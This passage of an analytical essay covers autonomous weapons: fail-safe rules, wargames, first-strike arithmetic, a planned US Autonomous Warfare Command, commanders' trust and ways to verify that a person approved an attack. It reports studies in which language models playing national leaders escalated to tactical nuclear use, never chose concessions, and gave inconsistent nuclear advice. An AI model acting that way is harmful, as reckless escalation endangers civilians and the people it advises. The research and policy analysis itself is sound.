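Whether these safeguards could prevent a catastrophic failure depends heavily on what an uncrewed vehicle may do when it loses contact with its operators. Scharre describes three possible rules. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved and may not use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also shoot back, and a "fail-deadly" vehicle may both shoot back and attack new targets it finds.

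Reusable drones create a further danger before a war begins. Launching a Harpy is itself a decision to use force, because the weapon does not come back, but a reusable drone can patrol a disputed border for weeks without firing. Scharre points out that if such a drone is allowed to choose its own targets, its owner may have left the decision to start a war to software.

### What wargames and simulations have found

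Few published wargames give both sides autonomous weapons. In an exploratory game that RAND, a US research institute, published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Some players also changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve. One game can show that these outcomes are possible, but not how often they would occur. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a 2025 game by Stanford's Hoover Institution that has the same limit. In that game, an AI-enabled defensive system makes a crisis over Taiwan escalate out of control, but this event was part of the script.

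There is also evidence that uncrewed weapons can calm a crisis. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg asked national security professionals how they would respond if a US aircraft were shot down. He told some groups, chosen at random, that it was a drone and others that it had a crew. The results supported his argument that states use force more often when they have drones but escalate less when they lose one. A reviewer for the peace research institute PRIO objects that this evidence covers one incident at a time, so frequent small attacks might cancel out the benefit. The drones in Lin-Greenberg's games were also remotely piloted, and he says in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that the effect of greater autonomy remains an open question.

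In most of the recent simulations, AI models play leaders or advisers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which five language models each ran eight imaginary nations, and all five escalated in some form. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) staged 21 nuclear crises between three newer models. Each turn, both players simultaneously chose a public signal and a secret action. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action had been replaced knew it was an accident. An opponent attacked by a malfunctioning weapon would likewise see the attack but not its cause.

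At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of the simulated accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game that had one.

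Payne's results come from three models in a small number of games, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines from those without. War on the Rocks calls it sweeping to read the results as proof that AI must make military decisions more dangerous. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players at first avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. The researchers, who had expected more escalation, then raised the stakes.

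*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, tests advice on single decisions. The researchers collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to many variations of 151 scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, mostly threatening. When the researchers asked the same question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. A model that gives a cautious answer in an approval test may therefore give a different one in a crisis.

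These studies are better evidence about software that might advise a commander in the minutes after a first mistaken attack than about weapons such as a howitzer drone or a ship's gun. None of them measures how such weapons would behave, since these weapons do not usually run on language models or decide national strategy.

### The advantage of acting first

In some fights, waiting even a few seconds for approval greatly increases the risk of being destroyed. Suppose two ships detect each other at the same moment, and each has one shot with a 70 per cent chance of destroying the other. If one ship waits and the other fires first, the ship that waits has a 70 per cent chance of being destroyed. The risk to the other ship is only 21 per cent (0.3 × 0.7), because it is lost only if it misses and its opponent then hits.

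The advantage of firing first shrinks if the ships are harder to hit. If each shot has a 20 per cent chance of success, a ship that fires first has a 16 per cent chance of being lost, compared with 20 per cent if it fires second. Decoys, armour and dispersal can therefore give a force time to keep people involved. The calculation also matters less for the howitzer drone, because the gun it targets usually cannot shoot back.

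A state might remove human control on purpose. Payne cites 2025 experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which automation seemed to make nuclear threats more credible, because a leader would have less chance to back down. The players in RAND's game who used autonomy settings to show resolve seem to have had a similar idea. Such a threat works only if the opponent knows about the setting and believes it is real.

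A state can shorten its tests or switch off an approval step without spending anything, so its military budget is a poor guide to whether it is dropping safeguards. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) disputes that the competition between rivals is an arms race, as people often call it, but uses a definition based on budgets. It requires military spending to grow by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a normal 4 to 5 per cent.

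### Mass production and the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up adoption of drones and robots. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will combine buying weapons with using them, so that troops, engineers and companies can adapt equipment quickly. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each military service will have its own component of the command.

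The command does not fully exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it and aims for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The department wants Congress to pass the necessary legislation, but according to a memo of 30 November, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". Winning the cost exchange means making an enemy spend more on stopping the drones than they cost to build.

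Cheap mass production puts armies under pressure to leave out safeguards that raise the price of each weapon. With $150 million, an army can buy 5,000 drones at $30,000 each. If a better fuze and a second sensor add $3,000 to each drone, it can buy about 4,545. Fewer wrong attacks may justify having 9 per cent fewer drones, but a command that measures success by cost and numbers will notice the smaller fleet first.

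A single command could also improve safety by collecting accident reports from every service and grounding all drones with a known fault within minutes. However, if it gave every service the same software, a flaw in that software would affect more weapons. The announcement covers uncrewed systems in general, many of which people will control remotely, and does not exempt autonomous weapons from Directive 3000.09.

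Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that NSPM-11, the June memorandum on military AI, keeps earlier language on human accountability but drops several layers of review before deployment. According to the article, the White House assumes that work on speed and safety can proceed in parallel. Paperwork can be handled that way, but a test that should decide whether a weapon enters service must be finished before that decision is made.

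### Will commanders refuse weapons they cannot trust?

Safeguards can also make a weapon more useful, because commanders avoid weapons that endanger their own troops, and a fast weapon gives no advantage while it is switched off. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, US forces kept Patriot on standby to prevent automatic engagements. Ukrainian soldiers stopped using the Altius when it kept failing.

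Suppose a drone unit destroys 70 enemy guns in 100 flights without an approval step, and 60 with one. If its commander considers one attack on friendly troops as bad as ten missed guns, the approval step is worthwhile once it prevents more than one such attack in 100 flights. A commander who ignores harm to civilians would leave them out of this calculation, so distrust of autonomous weapons protects a force's own soldiers better than it protects civilians.

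Trust can also be mistaken. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. A shared software flaw is especially likely to produce false confidence, because it may cause no trouble until it affects every system that shares it at once.

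Commanders' caution is likely to preserve safeguards in peacetime and in limited wars, but it is less dependable in the kind of war where a failure could do the most damage. Scharre expects states that fear for their survival to accept greater risks, and the losing side has the least time for tests.

### Can outsiders verify that a person approved an attack?

Arms-control inspectors have usually counted objects. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year and count the warheads on a chosen missile. But whether a drone needs a person's approval may depend on a single software setting, which the drone's owner can change minutes after an inspector leaves.

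Watching an attack does little to show who chose the target, because a drone makes the same dive whether an operator or its software chose it. The absence of a radio signal also proves little, because the operator may have chosen the target before losing contact. States are unwilling to reveal their software, since an enemy who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it. Advanced AI models pose a harder problem because, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no method exists to verify whether a model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

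In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who study arms control, proposed keeping secure records of attacks. In such a scheme, the control station stores the sensor image, the time and the name of the person who approved the attack. Software then calculates a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The state sends only the hash to an international body and keeps the record secret. If someone later questions the attack, the state hands over the record and the body checks it against the hash.

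Inspectors could also sample the records. If 50 of 1,000 were false and they examined 50 at random, they would have about a 93 per cent chance of picking at least one false record, though they would still have to recognise it as false. A hash shows that nobody has changed a record since the state submitted the hash, but not that the record was true to begin with. Software could enter an officer's name automatically, or the officer could approve every target without looking. A state could also leave some attacks out, though a witness to an unrecorded attack would have evidence of cheating.

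Software inspections face similar limits. An inspector could check, without reading the code, whether the program on a randomly chosen drone matches the version the state declared. That would make it riskier to keep a forbidden version installed, but a state could store one elsewhere and load it when a war began.

Limits on visible features are easier to check. States could restrict the range of armed drones, the number of weapons each one carries, or how close to a border they may fly. Similarly, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or not, so inspectors did not have to determine which warhead a missile carried. But such limits also ban weapons that people control closely, and armies will resist losing them. Small drones are also easy to hide, as Ukraine showed when it concealed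 the drones for Operation Spiderweb in lorries.

A limit on weapons per drone would reduce the damage from a shared flaw regardless of who approved the attacks, so it is more useful against catastrophe than trying to prove that a person approved them. States can adopt some protections without verifying that rivals do the same, because they benefit either way. Launching drones in small waves protects an army's own troops from a software fault, and limiting automatic responses makes an unwanted war less likely. Human approval for each attack is harder to sustain in fast combat, because a side that requires it may lose to an opponent that has secretly abandoned it.
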